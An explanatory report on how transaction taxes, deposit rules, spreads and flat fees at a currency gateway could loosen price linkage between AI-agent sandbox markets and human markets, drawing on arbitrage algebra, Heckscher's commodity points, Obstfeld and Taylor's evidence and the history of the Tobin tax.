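# Transaction taxes and conversion charges as limits on arbitrage between AI agent markets and human markets

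## What it means to loosen the price link between two markets

Arbitrage is buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Traders who do this push the two prices together and link the markets, so a shortage or panic that moves the price in one soon moves it in the other. Economists and governments have looked for ways to loosen this link without breaking it, such as a small tax on every currency conversion, a compulsory deposit on incoming money, and a gap between the rates at which a currency is bought and sold. The same question now comes up for markets in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and make purchases on someone's behalf, trade mostly with one another. If those markets have their own currency, someone has to decide how much to charge for converting it into ordinary money.

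### One trade across two markets

Computing time makes a convenient case, since agents need it to run and people and firms buy it too. Outside any agent market, a customer can rent an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, by the hour. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Now suppose that a sandbox, meaning a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, also sells H100 hours. The price there is in agent credits, a currency that circulates only inside. A gateway, the place where credits and dollars change hands, swaps one credit for one dollar in either direction and charges nothing. (The sandbox and its figures are invented.)

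One morning the agents have more work than usual and bid the price of an hour up to 3.01 credits. A trader rents 1,000 hours outside for $2,740, sells them inside for 3,010 credits, and exchanges the credits for $3,010 at the gateway. She has made $270 and can immediately repeat the trade. But her buying makes hours scarcer outside and her selling makes them more plentiful inside, so each trade narrows the price gap until the two prices meet and there is no more profit to make.

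Where they meet depends on depth, the quantity that must be traded to move a market's price by one per cent. Call the two depths D_in and D_out. Moving Q hours into the sandbox lowers the inside price by about Q/D_in per cent and raises the outside price by about Q/D_out per cent. A gap of g per cent closes when those two movements add up to g, which gives

outside market's share of the adjustment = D_in / (D_in + D_out).

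If it takes 10,000 hours to move the inside price by one per cent and 90,000 to move the outside price as much, the outside price makes about a tenth of the adjustment. After about 84,000 hours have crossed, the inside price has fallen 24 cents and the outside price has risen 3 cents, leaving both near 2.77.

Price linkage is the degree to which a price change in one market moves the price of the same thing in another. It can be stronger in one direction than the other. In the example, nine tenths of a price rise outside the sandbox would reach it, but only a tenth of a rise inside would reach the outside market, because the sandbox market is shallower. This limits the effect on the human economy only while the sandbox stays small. If the two markets were equally deep, half of any price disturbance in one would reach the other.

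Economists call the end point of this process the law of one price. With no transport costs, tariffs or other frictions, and with free competition and flexible prices, identical goods sell for the same price once both prices are in a common currency. The market for computing time is some way from this ideal. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data firm Silicon Data, said in an announcement by the Chicago derivatives exchange CME Group (2026) that two companies buying the same capacity could pay "wildly different prices". Li has an interest in saying so, because she sells a benchmark meant to fix the problem. Still, the median advertised rate that EconoTimes gave for the same October week was $3.53, 29 per cent above the index of completed rentals. Part of that gap is the usual difference between asking prices and completed deals. CME Group had planned to list futures on rental prices in early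 October, which would have given buyers a public reference price, but The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that the contracts would not have regulatory approval by then.

Arbitrage also requires the goods in both markets to be the same. An hour on Nvidia's newer B200 chip costs about twice as much as an H100 hour, but Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an Arabic newspaper report on the planned futures, notes that one is no substitute for the other, so the price difference is not an arbitrage opportunity. Computing time is also hard to store, as Li told Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. The trader in the example cannot hold her hours and wait; she has to find a buyer inside before they run out. The link is therefore somewhat loose before anyone levies a charge, and a designer who forgets this will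 overestimate the charge's effect.

### What the link is good for, and what comes through it

The link gives the sandbox accurate prices. Suppose nobody could move H100 hours or money across the boundary, and the inside price settled at 1.50 credits an hour. An agent might then spend an hour on a job worth 1.60 credits when a laboratory outside would have paid $2.74 for that hour. With arbitrage, agents can see from the inside price roughly what their computing time is worth to others and drop jobs worth less than that. A small market benefits a good deal from this link to a larger one because it has few traders and little information of its own.

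Outside shocks enter the sandbox by the same route. The cost of renting an H100 rose 63 per cent in one month of 2026, according to data from the firm Ornn cited by Semafor. On the depths assumed above, such a rise would take the inside price from 2.74 to about 4.25 credits, though it is doubtful that those depths would hold over so large a move. Agents would put off a lot of work even though nothing had happened in the sandbox. Al Bayan reports that the same rental price fell from $8 an hour at the height of the chip shortage in early 2024 to under $2 by late 2025.

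Price changes can also spread in the other direction, from the agent market to the human one. If a fault in a popular agent makes thousands of copies sell their computing time at once, the price in the agent market could halve within seconds. Traders would then buy the cheap hours and sell them in the human market, lowering the price there even though human customers want as much computing time as before. Traders can close a price gap without knowing its cause, so arbitrage transmits the effects of a software fault in the same way as those of a real shortage, although only the shortage should affect prices in the other market. Most of the difficulty in designing a charge comes from this.

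### The sandbox economy and its permeability

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced the idea of the sandbox as an economic unit in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They sort agent economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how permeable they are. Permeability is the extent to which events in the sandbox affect the human economy and vice versa. The researchers expect the present course to lead to an unplanned, highly permeable economy. With no boundary at all, AI agents would be taking part in the ordinary economy, and the term "sandbox" would no longer apply.

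Permeability is a wider notion than price linkage. Tomašev and colleagues include under it the fraud that agents might commit against people and the jobs that a sandbox might displace, and a charge on changing money would do little about either. Such a charge can act on the financial part of their worry, which is mainly about speed. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them in real time. They compare this with high-frequency trading and with the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices that many researchers attribute to the interaction of automated trading programs. They argue that a crash of that kind in a permeable enough sandbox could spill over into the real economy. This is an argument by analogy, without a model of how far such a crash would travel. The depth arithmetic above suggests that its reach would depend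 heavily on the size of the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues seem to agree, since they make the achievable insulation depend on how much of all economic activity passes through the sandbox.

The paper argues that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents work for people, and sooner or later they have to trade with people and firms that use ordinary money. An agent that books a holiday, for example, must pay a hotel. The paper supports sealed sandboxes for testing and suggests that regulators might require them for agents meant for high-risk sectors. But a working agent economy needs points of contact with the human one, so the paper argues for partial insulation and expresses doubt that more could be achieved even in the best circumstances.

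They also doubt that anyone could achieve it alone. They call permeability a controllable design variable, yet hold that it is a collective property no single actor controls. They cite Thomas Schelling, the economist who in 1973 asked why hockey players went without helmets that many of them would have voted to make compulsory. Similarly, a company that lets its agents pay directly in dollars gets all the convenience, while the added risk of contagion falls on everybody. This seriously limits a conversion charge, because if one gateway's operator charges for passage while another gateway is free, the price link between the two economies hardly changes.

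Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a separate currency for agents might partly insulate the rest of the economy from fast agent trading. The example of the H100 hours shows that the currency cannot do this by itself. If one credit can be exchanged for one dollar on demand and free of charge, the trader's calculation is the same as if the sandbox used dollars. The separate currency does create a conversion point where someone can set terms for moving between the two markets. Without it, there is no obvious place to collect a charge.

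The paper says little about the terms of exchange. Regulation would have to ensure that exchange did not compromise the intended level of insulation or the purpose of the agent currencies, and this might involve some human oversight. The second condition is important because in one scheme the paper describes, every user starts with the same number of credits, so that a rich user's agent cannot simply outbid a poor user's agent for shared resources. Free conversion would quickly undo that. Human oversight is hard to reconcile with the paper's observation that people are too slow to supervise agents in real time. An official could hardly approve a few million small conversions a day, though a few large ones would be manageable.

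*Virtual Agent Economies* does not propose a tax or a fee on conversion. The only taxes it mentions are negative income taxes, as support for displaced workers. The closest it comes is a limit on quantity, in a remark about community currencies, the local money that some towns and associations issue. A strict design would forbid exchanging them, and a looser one would keep any exchange "at a fairly low limit".

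*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by mostly the same authors, comes closer. It describes a dilemma it calls "the leakage problem": an agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. The paper cites the Tobin tax and proposes micro-taxes on agents' interactions with one another. These taxes are meant to deter spam, such as agents that negotiate by brute force or query a service thousands of times because each attempt costs almost nothing, though the paper notes that they carry risks of their own. Such a tax would also make arbitrage slightly more expensive, since every arbitrage includes a trade inside the sandbox, but it would fall on all the trades that stay within the sandbox too.

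### Between free exchange and a ban

A conversion wedge is any cost, whether a tax, a deposit or a spread, of moving value between two markets. The cases of interest lie between free exchange, where the wedge is zero, and a ban, which works like a wedge too large for any price gap to cover. If people obeyed the ban, the two prices could drift apart without limit.

Suppose that the gateway takes 2 per cent whenever someone changes credits into dollars. The trader who sells an H100 hour inside for 3.01 credits now loses 6 cents of her 27-cent gain. She still trades. But she stops sooner, while the inside price is still five or six cents above the outside one, because closing the rest would cost her more than it brought in. Gaps of that size can now persist, and small disturbances stay where they arose. (How wide this range of unprofitable gaps is under a given charge takes some working out,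 and depends on how many times the money has to cross.)

A cap on quantity has almost the opposite effect to a charge. Under a daily limit on conversions, traders close even tiny price gaps until the limit is reached, after which the markets are no longer linked, however large the gap. A charge leaves tiny gaps open but doesn't stop traders from closing large ones. When the faulty agents in the earlier example halve the price of computing time, a 2 per cent charge slightly reduces traders' profit but doesn't keep the shock from reaching the other market. This is a concern for anyone who wants a charge mainly as protection against crashes.

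Three instruments can create the wedge:

- A percentage tax takes a fixed share of every conversion; the Tobin tax, which the American economist James Tobin proposed for currencies in the 1970s, is the standard model.
- A deposit rule, or unremunerated reserve requirement, makes whoever brings money in leave part of it in an account for a fixed time without interest, as Chile did from 1991 to 1998.
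- A spread means that the gateway sells credits for more than it pays to buy them back, so that anyone who converts and later converts back loses the difference.

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes a different kind of deposit, a bond that an agent posts before taking on high-stakes work and forfeits only for malicious or negligent conduct. Under Chile's rule, every investor subject to the requirement lost the interest on their deposit, however well they behaved.

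Before choosing among these, a designer must decide which shocks should stay on their own side. The designer might want a chip shortage to affect prices in the sandbox, so that agents economise, but want a bidding fault to stay inside it. A gateway cannot detect these causes. It can measure how much money is crossing, in which direction, and perhaps how long it stays, so the designer has to write rules based on those measurements, and the rules will only roughly match the aim. For instance, a charge on money leaving the sandbox discourages a trader from bringing in computing hours to relieve a shortage, because she must pay the charge when she converts her credits back into dollars to collect her profit.

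The designer must also decide how much price error to accept. With the 2 per cent charge, the price of an H100 hour inside the agent market can be wrong by five or six cents for as long as the disturbance lasts, and agents will plan their work using the wrong price. That error may be too small to notice in a market where advertised and completed rental prices already differ by 29 per cent, but it would determine whether agents that resell computing time on a one per cent margin stay in business.

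## Working out how far two prices can drift apart

Simple algebra gives the price gap that can persist under a conversion charge. Suppose a block of computing time costs $100 outside the sandbox, and the gateway exchanges dollars and credits one for one but keeps a fraction t of every amount it converts in either direction.

If the block is cheaper inside, the trader changes $100 into 100(1 − t) credits, buys inside and sells outside. She comes out ahead only if the block costs fewer than 100(1 − t) credits, which is 99 credits when t is 1 per cent. If the block is dearer inside, she buys it outside for $100, sells it inside for p credits and changes them into p(1 − t) dollars. Now she needs p to exceed 100/(1 − t), or about 101.01 credits. At any inside price between 99 and 101.01 neither trade pays. This range of gaps too small to repay the cost of arbitrage is the no-arbitrage band. For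 an outside price P it runs

from P(1 − t) to P / (1 − t).

The band is slightly wider above the outside price than below it because the charge on the way out falls on a larger sum. The difference is negligible at 1 per cent, but at 10 per cent the band runs from $90 to $111. The band also moves with the outside price. If a chip shortage raises that price to $150, the band at 1 per cent becomes $148.50 to $151.50, and the inside price has to follow.

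Each of these trades needs only one conversion, since the computing time goes one way and the money goes the other, but a trade in something that cannot leave the sandbox needs two. An example is a token that pays a share of an agent business's income and can be traded only inside the sandbox. An outsider who thinks it is underpriced has to bring money in, buy the token, wait for the price to rise, sell, and take the money out again. The two charges leave her with 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent, of her money, so the token must rise by just over 2 per cent before she breaks even. The same 1 per cent charge therefore allows about twice as much mispricing in these assets.

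### Heckscher's commodity points

The Swedish economist Eli Heckscher described a band of this kind in 1916, for goods shipped between countries. His fellow Swede Gustav Cassel was then arguing that the exchange rate between two paper currencies depends on what each will buy at home, a theory called purchasing power parity. Heckscher criticised this approach in his article, according to Henriksson and Lundahl in *Janusansiktet Eli Heckscher*, a Swedish anthology of his work. As later economists retell his point, arbitrage between countries costs money, so a good can have different prices in two countries as long as the difference is less than the cost of shipping. The limits of this range are called commodity points. They resemble the gold points of the gold standard, the exchange rates beyond which it was cheaper to ship gold abroad than to buy foreign currency.

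Economists made little use of the article until the 1980s and 1990s. In 1997, Obstfeld and Taylor tested its idea statistically in *Nonlinear Aspects of Goods-Market Arbitrage and Adjustment*, estimating commodity points from price data. Earlier studies had found that when the price levels of two countries drift apart, half of the gap takes four to five years to disappear, which seems very slow for arbitrage. Obstfeld and Taylor suspected that these studies mixed months when the gap is too small to be worth trading on, so nothing pulls the prices together, with months when it is large and traders close it fairly quickly.

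Their model treats the two cases separately. Write x for the gap between two prices, measured from its long-run trend, and c for the edge of the band. From one month to the next the gap changes by

- a purely random amount, if x lies between −c and c;
- λ(x − c) plus a random amount, if x is above c, with the mirror image below −c.

The convergence speed λ is a negative fraction. If it is −0.1, a tenth of the excess over the band's edge disappears each month. Arbitrage therefore shrinks a large gap only until it reaches c. To test the effect of ignoring the band, Obstfeld and Taylor generated artificial prices with a λ of −0.1 and fitted the usual model, which has no band. In 500 repetitions, the estimate was typically about −0.05, half the true speed.

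They then compared monthly consumer price indices for 32 cities and countries with those of the United States from 1980 to 1995. For each series they tried a range of band widths and kept the one that fitted best. The averages were as follows.

| Goods | Band, either side of parity | Half-life of a gap outside the band | Half-life in the model without a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumer goods | 7.1% | 8.0 months | 17.8 months |
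| Clothing | 7.8% | 4.1 months | 8.7 months |
| Food | 9.8% | 5.6 months | 24.3 months |
| Fuel | 7.2% | 3.3 months | 8.4 months |

The half-life in the third column is the time it takes for half of the excess beyond the band's edge to disappear. The band widths are close to common estimates of the cost of shipping goods between countries, and they vary roughly as expected. For food, the band averaged 2.1 per cent among American cities and 12 per cent for European countries. Bands were generally wider for distant places and for those with volatile exchange rates, though Obstfeld and Taylor warn that a few clusters of neighbouring countries account for much of this pattern.

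The evidence for the band is weaker than the table suggests. In most cases Obstfeld and Taylor's tests could not reject the ordinary model without a band, which they attribute to short price series. The widths also depend on how the trend is treated. When they left long-run trends in the data, the average band was 13.9 per cent instead of 7.1 for all goods, and 25.3 instead of 9.8 for food. They call these results qualitatively similar, which is fair as to whether a band exists, but the estimated widths differ substantially. A price index for clothing also covers a changing mixture of garments and shop rents, so it is quite different from the identical good that the theory assumes.

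Gold comes closer to that ideal. *The Purchasing Power Parity Debate* (Taylor and Taylor, 2004), a survey of this research, reports a study by Canjels, Prakash-Canjels and Taylor of daily dollar–sterling exchange rates from 1879 to 1913, when both currencies were convertible into gold. The study found movements consistent with a band. This is probably the closer precedent for someone designing a gateway, because it involves exchanging one money for another.

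The research also suggests that a band can be wider than the visible costs alone would make it. Obstfeld and Taylor point to sunk costs, money that a trader cannot recover once spent, such as the cost of setting up shops abroad. If she doubts that a price gap will last, she waits for a bigger one before spending the money. An arbitrage program for a new agent market also has sunk costs, because somebody must write it, test it and fund its accounts. For a designer, c is therefore the whole cost of arbitrage, and the gateway's charge may be the smaller part of it.

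The edge can also be gradual. Taylor and Taylor note that shipping costs differ between goods, so as the general price levels of two countries move apart, arbitrage becomes worthwhile in one good after another and the pull back gradually strengthens. Traders in a sandbox would also have different costs, since some will have cheaper software than others. As the price gap widens, the traders with the lowest costs will be the first to trade against it.

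### How much of a shock gets through

The same reasoning shows how much of a shock in one market reaches the other. The formula below is original to this report. It extends the depth arithmetic for the H100 trade, and D_in and D_out are again the depths of the two markets.

Let the two prices start out equal, and let something push the inside price down by G per cent. Call the total cost of arbitrage c per cent. If G is smaller than c, nobody trades and the outside price stays where it was. If G is larger, traders buy inside and sell outside until the gap has shrunk to c. Moving a quantity Q shifts the two prices by Q/D_in and Q/D_out per cent, as before, but the two movements now add up only to the part of the gap that exceeds the cost:

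Q/D_in + Q/D_out = G − c.

Solving for Q and dividing by D_out gives

fall in the outside price = (G − c) × D_in / (D_in + D_out).

Take an outside market nine times as deep as the inside one, so that the fraction is one tenth, and a 10 per cent fall inside. With no charge, and no other costs, the outside price falls by 1.0 per cent. A 1 per cent charge reduces this to 0.9 per cent, and a 5 per cent charge to 0.5 per cent. Other shocks give these results:

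| Fall in the inside price | Outside fall, no charge | Outside fall, 1% charge | Outside fall, 5% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | none | none |
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | none |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

A charge blocks any shock smaller than itself and reduces every larger shock by the same amount. A 5 per cent charge therefore blocks a 3 per cent fall completely but removes only a sixth of a 30 per cent fall. If faulty agents halve the inside price and the operator wants the outside price to fall by no more than 1 per cent, the formula gives a charge of 40 per cent, which few people would pay for an ordinary conversion.

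Unlike the charge, the relative depth of the two markets reduces a fall in proportion to its size. If the outside market were nineteen times as deep as the sandbox, a 10 per cent fall inside would lower the outside price by 0.5 per cent with no charge at all, the same as with the 5 per cent charge above. A 30 per cent fall would lower it by 1.5 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent under the charge. For anyone mainly worried about a crash, the size of the sandbox probably matters more than the rate charged at the gateway.

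When a shock starts outside, D_out replaces D_in in the numerator, and the fraction becomes nine tenths. A 10 per cent fall outside lowers the inside price by 9.0 per cent with no charge, 8.1 per cent with a 1 per cent charge and 4.5 per cent with a 5 per cent charge. In absolute terms, the charge protects the small inside market far more than the large outside one, although in an agent economy it is usually justified as protection for the large one.

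The charge makes the outside market steadier but the inside price less accurate. After the 10 per cent fall, free arbitrage would bring the inside price back to within 1 per cent of its starting level. With the 5 per cent charge, it stays 5.5 per cent below that level.

The formula depends on four assumptions. The first is that price impact is linear, which is reasonable for price changes of a few per cent but doubtful for changes of thirty per cent. The second is that traders have enough money to close every profitable gap. The third is that the charge leaves both depths unchanged, though it may well drive some traders away. The fourth is that the shock lasts long enough for arbitrage to finish. Obstfeld and Taylor's half-lives of several months are for goods in shops. Agents trading computing time would presumably need far less time, but nobody has measured it. If arbitrage took a day,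 the price effect of a fault repaired within an hour would only partly reach the other market.

The formula also assumes that a shock in one market reaches the other only through trade, but prices can also move on news. The economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson explains that in the wheat trade between Chicago and Liverpool, merchants who expected shipments released wheat from their warehouses at once, so the Liverpool price fell before any ship arrived. This channel is weaker for computing time, which is hard to store. But an outside supplier who sees the inside price fall may still cut her own price, whatever the charge at the gateway.

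### When the price already sits at the edge

The two prices will seldom be exactly equal when a shock arrives, and the gap between them affects how far the outside price moves. With the 1 per cent charge and the same depths, a 3 per cent rise in the inside price raises the outside price by 0.2 per cent if the two were equal beforehand. If the inside price was at the bottom of the band, it has to cross the whole band before anyone trades, and the outside price rises by only 0.1 per cent. If it was already at the top, trading starts at once and the outside price rises by 0.3 per cent, just as it would with no charge.

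A steady flow in one direction can hold the price at its upper limit indefinitely. Suppose the operator gives agents credits every day, and the agents spend many of them on computing time from outside firms. The firms sell through their own agents, which cash out the earnings at the gateway and pay the 1 per cent charge. For computing time that sells for $100 outside, they need about 101 credits inside. They will not accept less, and competition among them keeps the price from going much higher. When demand inside increases, the firms move more hours into the sandbox, and the outside price rises with the inside one. The charge absorbs none of the increase because the inside price already covers it.

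A fall in price can also pass from one market to the other. In Persson's wheat example, when the price difference between Chicago and Liverpool did not cover the cost of transport, Liverpool merchants held back their stocks and ordered less from Chicago. The price rose in Liverpool and fell in Chicago, which widened the gap back towards the transport cost. In the sandbox, a small fall in the inside price would lead outside firms to sell fewer hours there and more at home, which would lower the outside price. The charge starts to insulate the outside price only when the fall is large enough to stop those firms selling inside altogether, because they then have no inside sales left to move home.

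A sandbox that constantly buys its computing time from outside may therefore get almost no protection from a charge, even against the small disturbances that a charge handles best. The operator can check for this in the gateway's records. If sellers of computing time keep converting credits into dollars day after day, the price of that time has probably drifted as far from the outside price as the charge allows.

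### Traders with money on both sides

So far the trader has converted her money on every trade. She can avoid most conversions by keeping a balance in dollars and another in credits. Suppose she holds 50,000 of each. On Monday a block of computing time costs $100 outside and 99.4 credits inside, so she spends 20,000 credits on blocks and sells them outside for about $20,120. On Tuesday the inside price is 100.6 credits, so she buys blocks outside for $20,000 and sells them inside for 20,120 credits. Each balance is now about 120 higher than when she started. Both gaps were within the 1 per cent band, but she closed them at a profit without paying the gateway.

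She pays only on the net amount that she has to convert when one balance runs low. If in a month she buys 100,000 credits' worth inside and sells 90,000 credits' worth there, she has to convert about $10,000 to refill her credit balance. The charge on that is $100, which spread over $190,000 of trading comes to about 0.05 per cent. In general

effective charge = t × (net amount converted / total amount traded).

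This narrows the band, though not to zero. Idle balances earn little, and credits may lose their value if the sandbox fails. As her credits run down, she will also wait for wider gaps, because the next purchase is more likely to force a conversion.

Netting works best against price disturbances that soon reverse, such as everyday noise. Most of these are small enough for the charge to block, but netting removes much of that effect. When a shock moves the price lastingly in one direction, netting helps a trader only until her balance runs out. After that she pays the full charge and the full band applies again. A designer who calculates the band from the published rate will overestimate its width wherever a few large traders keep money on both sides, which is one reason to estimate the band from actual prices once the market is running.

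### Fixed fees and one-way charges

The gateway could charge a flat fee per conversion instead of a percentage. A one-dollar fee is 20 per cent of a $5 conversion but only 0.001 per cent of a $100,000 one, so it hardly matters to anyone converting large sums. With a flat fee, the width of the band depends on how much money traders can make by closing a gap.

In this example, the inside market has a depth of 10,000 hours, meaning that a trade of that size moves its price by 1 per cent. The outside market has a depth of 90,000 hours and a price of $2.74 an hour. Closing a gap of g per cent requires moving 9,000 × g hours. The trader earns the full gap on the first hour and nothing on the last, so she earns half of it on average, and her profit before charges is about 123 × g² dollars. If the gateway charges $100 per conversion and she converts once, the smallest gap she can profitably close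 is about 0.9 per cent. She would not close a gap of 0.5 per cent, because it would bring in only $31.

A gap of 2 per cent would bring in about $490, so she pays the fee and trades. The gateway charges her nothing extra for further hours, so she keeps trading until the gap closes completely. Under a 1 per cent charge, she would have stopped with 1 per cent still open. A flat fee therefore blocks shocks below its threshold and lets larger ones through in full. Obstfeld and Taylor describe a variant of their model that behaves like this, in which a large gap shrinks towards the middle of the band, but they chose to estimate the version in which it shrinks to the edge.

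The flat fee also does less to keep the two prices apart as the markets grow, just when the sandbox becomes large enough to matter to people outside it. If both markets became ten times as deep, arbitrage would close any gap above about 0.3 per cent despite the same $100 fee, while the band under a percentage charge would not change. A flat fee may still discourage agents from making thousands of tiny conversions, though they could respond by pooling them.

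The remaining choice is whether to charge in both directions or in one. With a rate of t_in on money entering the sandbox and t_out on money leaving, the band runs

from P(1 − t_in) to P / (1 − t_out).

If the outside price is 100, a charge of 1 per cent each way lets the inside price move within a band from 99 to 101.01. A charge of 2 per cent on exit alone gives a band from 100 to 102.04. The bands are nearly the same width, and a round trip costs nearly the same, but with the exit charge alone, traders will let the inside price rise above the outside price and not fall below it.

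Whether the charge applies on entry or exit determines which shocks it can contain. When a fault makes the inside price collapse, traders bring dollars in to buy the cheap hours and never change credits into dollars, so an entry charge would slow them but an exit charge would not. An entry charge would also leave traders free to relieve a shortage inside, because they could bring in hours from outside, sell them for credits and cash out without paying it. But it would fall on everyone who brings money in to hire an agent, including people with no interest in arbitrage.

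## Charging a percentage on each currency conversion: the Tobin tax

The idea of calming a market by taxing its trades is older than any proposal to tax currencies. In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), the British economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that a substantial tax on all share transactions might be the most useful reform available to reduce the weight of speculation in the United States. He thought Americans rarely bought a share for its income and mostly hoped that its price would rise. In London, he thought, brokers' fees and a heavy transfer tax made dealing on the stock exchange expensive enough to rule out many of the trades typical of Wall Street.

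Keynes's tax would have fallen on every trade within one market. James Tobin proposed taxing only conversions between currencies, leaving trade within each currency untaxed. In a sandbox, Keynes's tax would apply to every deal between agents, while Tobin's would apply only to conversions at the gateway to human markets.

### Tobin's diagnosis

Tobin first made his proposal in lectures at Princeton in 1972, where by his own account it "fell like a stone in a deep well". He repeated it in a 1978 address to the Eastern Economic Association, whose journal later reprinted it as Tobin's *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (2003). Economists were then debating whether governments should fix exchange rates or let them float, but Tobin thought the main problem under either system was that private financial capital moved too easily between currencies. Money could cross borders almost instantly, while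 workers and the prices of goods adjusted slowly, so a change of mood among investors could harm jobs and output.

Tobin was particularly concerned about interest rates. Suppose a central bank cuts its rate to 3 per cent to reduce unemployment while rates elsewhere stay at 5 per cent. Investors sell its currency and lend their money abroad. If the government has promised a fixed exchange rate, it must spend its foreign reserves or raise the interest rate again. If the currency floats, it falls and makes imports more expensive, which may also persuade the central bank to reverse the cut. An interest rate is the price of a loan, so this is price linkage between two loan markets, which limits what each central bank can do.

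Tobin thought a common currency with a common economic policy would remove the problem, but he did not expect one in the twentieth century. He instead recommended separating the currencies somewhat, to "throw some sand in the wheels" of the money markets. Every country would charge the same percentage tax on each spot conversion, meaning an exchange at the current market rate for prompt delivery. Each government would collect the tax within its own territory, so Britain would tax an exchange of dollars for marks at a London bank even though no sterling was involved. The tax would also apply to payments for imports. Tobin did not want to hamper trade, but he saw no other way to catch financial transactions disguised as trade.

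Tobin expected the tax to give governments back "some fraction of the short-run autonomy" they had before currency conversion became so easy. His aim was the same almost twenty years later, when Tobin (1996), in *A currency transactions tax, why and how*, again described the tax as a way to let domestic interest rates differ between countries.

By the 1990s, many of the tax's supporters wanted it mainly for the revenue. *How Well Do Foreign Exchange Markets Function* (Frankel, 1995) estimated that a worldwide tax of 0.1 per cent might raise $166 billion a year, and observed that many who had revived the idea in the 1990s hoped to use it to pay for international projects. *Revenue Potential of the Currency Transaction Tax for Development Finance* (Nissanke, 2003) treated the tax "first and foremost" as a source of revenue. Tobin had only suggested that the proceeds could go to the International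 Monetary Fund or the World Bank. Raising revenue conflicts with loosening the link between markets, because the tax collects money only from conversions that go ahead but loosens the link by preventing conversions. A gateway operator who came to depend on the income would have a reason to keep the rate low and the number of conversions high.

### Why a flat charge weighs most on short stays

At 0.5 per cent per conversion, moving money into another currency and back costs about 1 per cent, whether the money stays there for a week or for ten years. Interest builds up with time, so comparing the two means dividing the cost by the length of the stay in years. A 1 per cent cost comes to about 52 per cent a year for a stay of one week, 12 per cent for one month and 1 per cent for one year.

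These figures add up the costs without compounding. With compounding, an investor who made 52 such trips in a row would need to earn about 68 per cent over the year to break even. The European Parliament's briefing *Tobin Tax* gives yearly costs of both 104 and 181 per cent for a one-week trip taxed at 1 per cent each way, because only the second figure is compounded.

The difference in interest rates that the tax permits follows from the same reasoning. Let i be the yearly interest rate at home, i* the rate abroad, t the tax on each conversion and y the length of the stay in years. An investor who sends $100 abroad has 100(1 − t) left after the first conversion. This earns interest and then bears the tax again on the way back. She does no better than at home unless

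(1 − t)² × (1 + i*y) > 1 + iy.

For small taxes, the foreign rate must therefore exceed the home rate by roughly 2t/y. The table below shows the results for a tax of 0.5 per cent and a home rate of 5 per cent. The last row uses compound interest.

| Length of stay | Yearly cost of the tax | Foreign rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 365% | 373% |
| One week | 52% | 57.4% |
| One month | 12% | 17.1% |
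| Three months | 4% | 9.1% |
| One year | 1% | 6.1% |
| Ten years | 0.1% | 5.1% |

In Tobin's example of a 1 per cent tax, foreign interest rates would have to exceed domestic rates by 8 percentage points on short-term government bills, or 2 points on one-year loans, to cover the tax. Even a much smaller tax has a large effect on very short investments. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Time for a Tobin Tax* (1999), with a 0.1 per cent tax and 5 per cent interest at home, a one-day foreign investment would need an annual rate of 77 per cent to break even.

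Some published figures for the foreign yield needed to offset the tax are too low for an investor who brings all her money back. Frankel calculates that with a 1 per cent tax and 10 per cent interest at home, the foreign yield must be 11 per cent for a one-year stay, 22 per cent for one month and 62 per cent for one week. These figures apply to an investor who leaves her capital abroad and brings back only the interest. If she brings back both, his formula for that case gives about 12, 34 and 115 per cent.

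Central banks have less freedom than the table seems to suggest, because investors can stay abroad for longer than one loan. When a three-month foreign bill matures, an investor can buy another without converting currency. If she expects the higher foreign rate to last a year, she can spread the 1 per cent cost over that year, so an advantage of little more than one percentage point is enough to attract her. The tax therefore protects a difference in rates only if that difference, multiplied by the number of years it is expected to last, stays below about 1 per cent. A central bank could keep its rate 4 points below the foreign one for three months, or 1 point below for a year. This fits Tobin's modest claim about the short run better than it fits hopes of an independent interest-rate policy.

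The same limit would apply to lending in a sandbox. If agents could lend credits to one another at 9 per cent while dollars earned 5 per cent, a 0.5 per cent charge on each conversion would keep outside money away for a few months at most, unless lenders feared that the credits would lose their value.

### Two cases for sand in the wheels

In *Two Cases for Sand in the Wheels of International Finance* (1994), Eichengreen, Tobin and Wyplosz defended the Tobin tax for countries with floating currencies and a different charge for European countries preparing to adopt a single currency.

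For floating currencies, they repeated Tobin's case with a tax of 0.5 per cent. They said its main purpose was to give national monetary policy more autonomy, which did not depend on steadier exchange rates, though they hoped for those too. The tax would have to apply everywhere at the same rate. If France alone taxed conversions, French banks could send francs to their foreign branches and sell them there tax-free. Frankel doubted that governments could close every such route. London already traded more dollars for marks than New York did, and he thought that if all the rich countries, Hong Kong and Singapore adopted the tax, the business would move to places like the Cayman Islands. Rival gateways could undercut a sandbox's conversion charge in the same way.

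In the European case, governments had to keep their exchange rates within agreed limits before they could join the monetary union. A trader who wanted to bet against the franc needed francs to sell, and mostly had to borrow them from French banks. Eichengreen and colleagues proposed that a bank lending its own currency to a non-resident should have to place an interest-free deposit, proportional to the loan, at the central bank. The bank would pass at least part of the cost on to the borrower. When a central bank raised interest rates to defend its currency, the bank would forgo more interest on the deposit, so speculating would automatically become more expensive, whereas a percentage tax stays the same during a crisis.

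Spain had tried something similar in the autumn of 1992, requiring a deposit on new bank lending to non-residents through currency swaps, the usual instrument for short-term speculation. It worked for a few days, but within a week the gap between peseta interest rates inside and outside Spain was too small to deter anyone, apparently because Spanish banks were sending pesetas to their London subsidiaries. Eichengreen and colleagues concluded that the rule must cover all loans to non-residents. They also argued that controls that can be partly evaded can still give governments time. Ireland, Spain and Portugal used controls and had to devalue, but they stayed in the European exchange-rate system, while Italy and Britain did without controls and were forced out. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of the controls from other differences between them.

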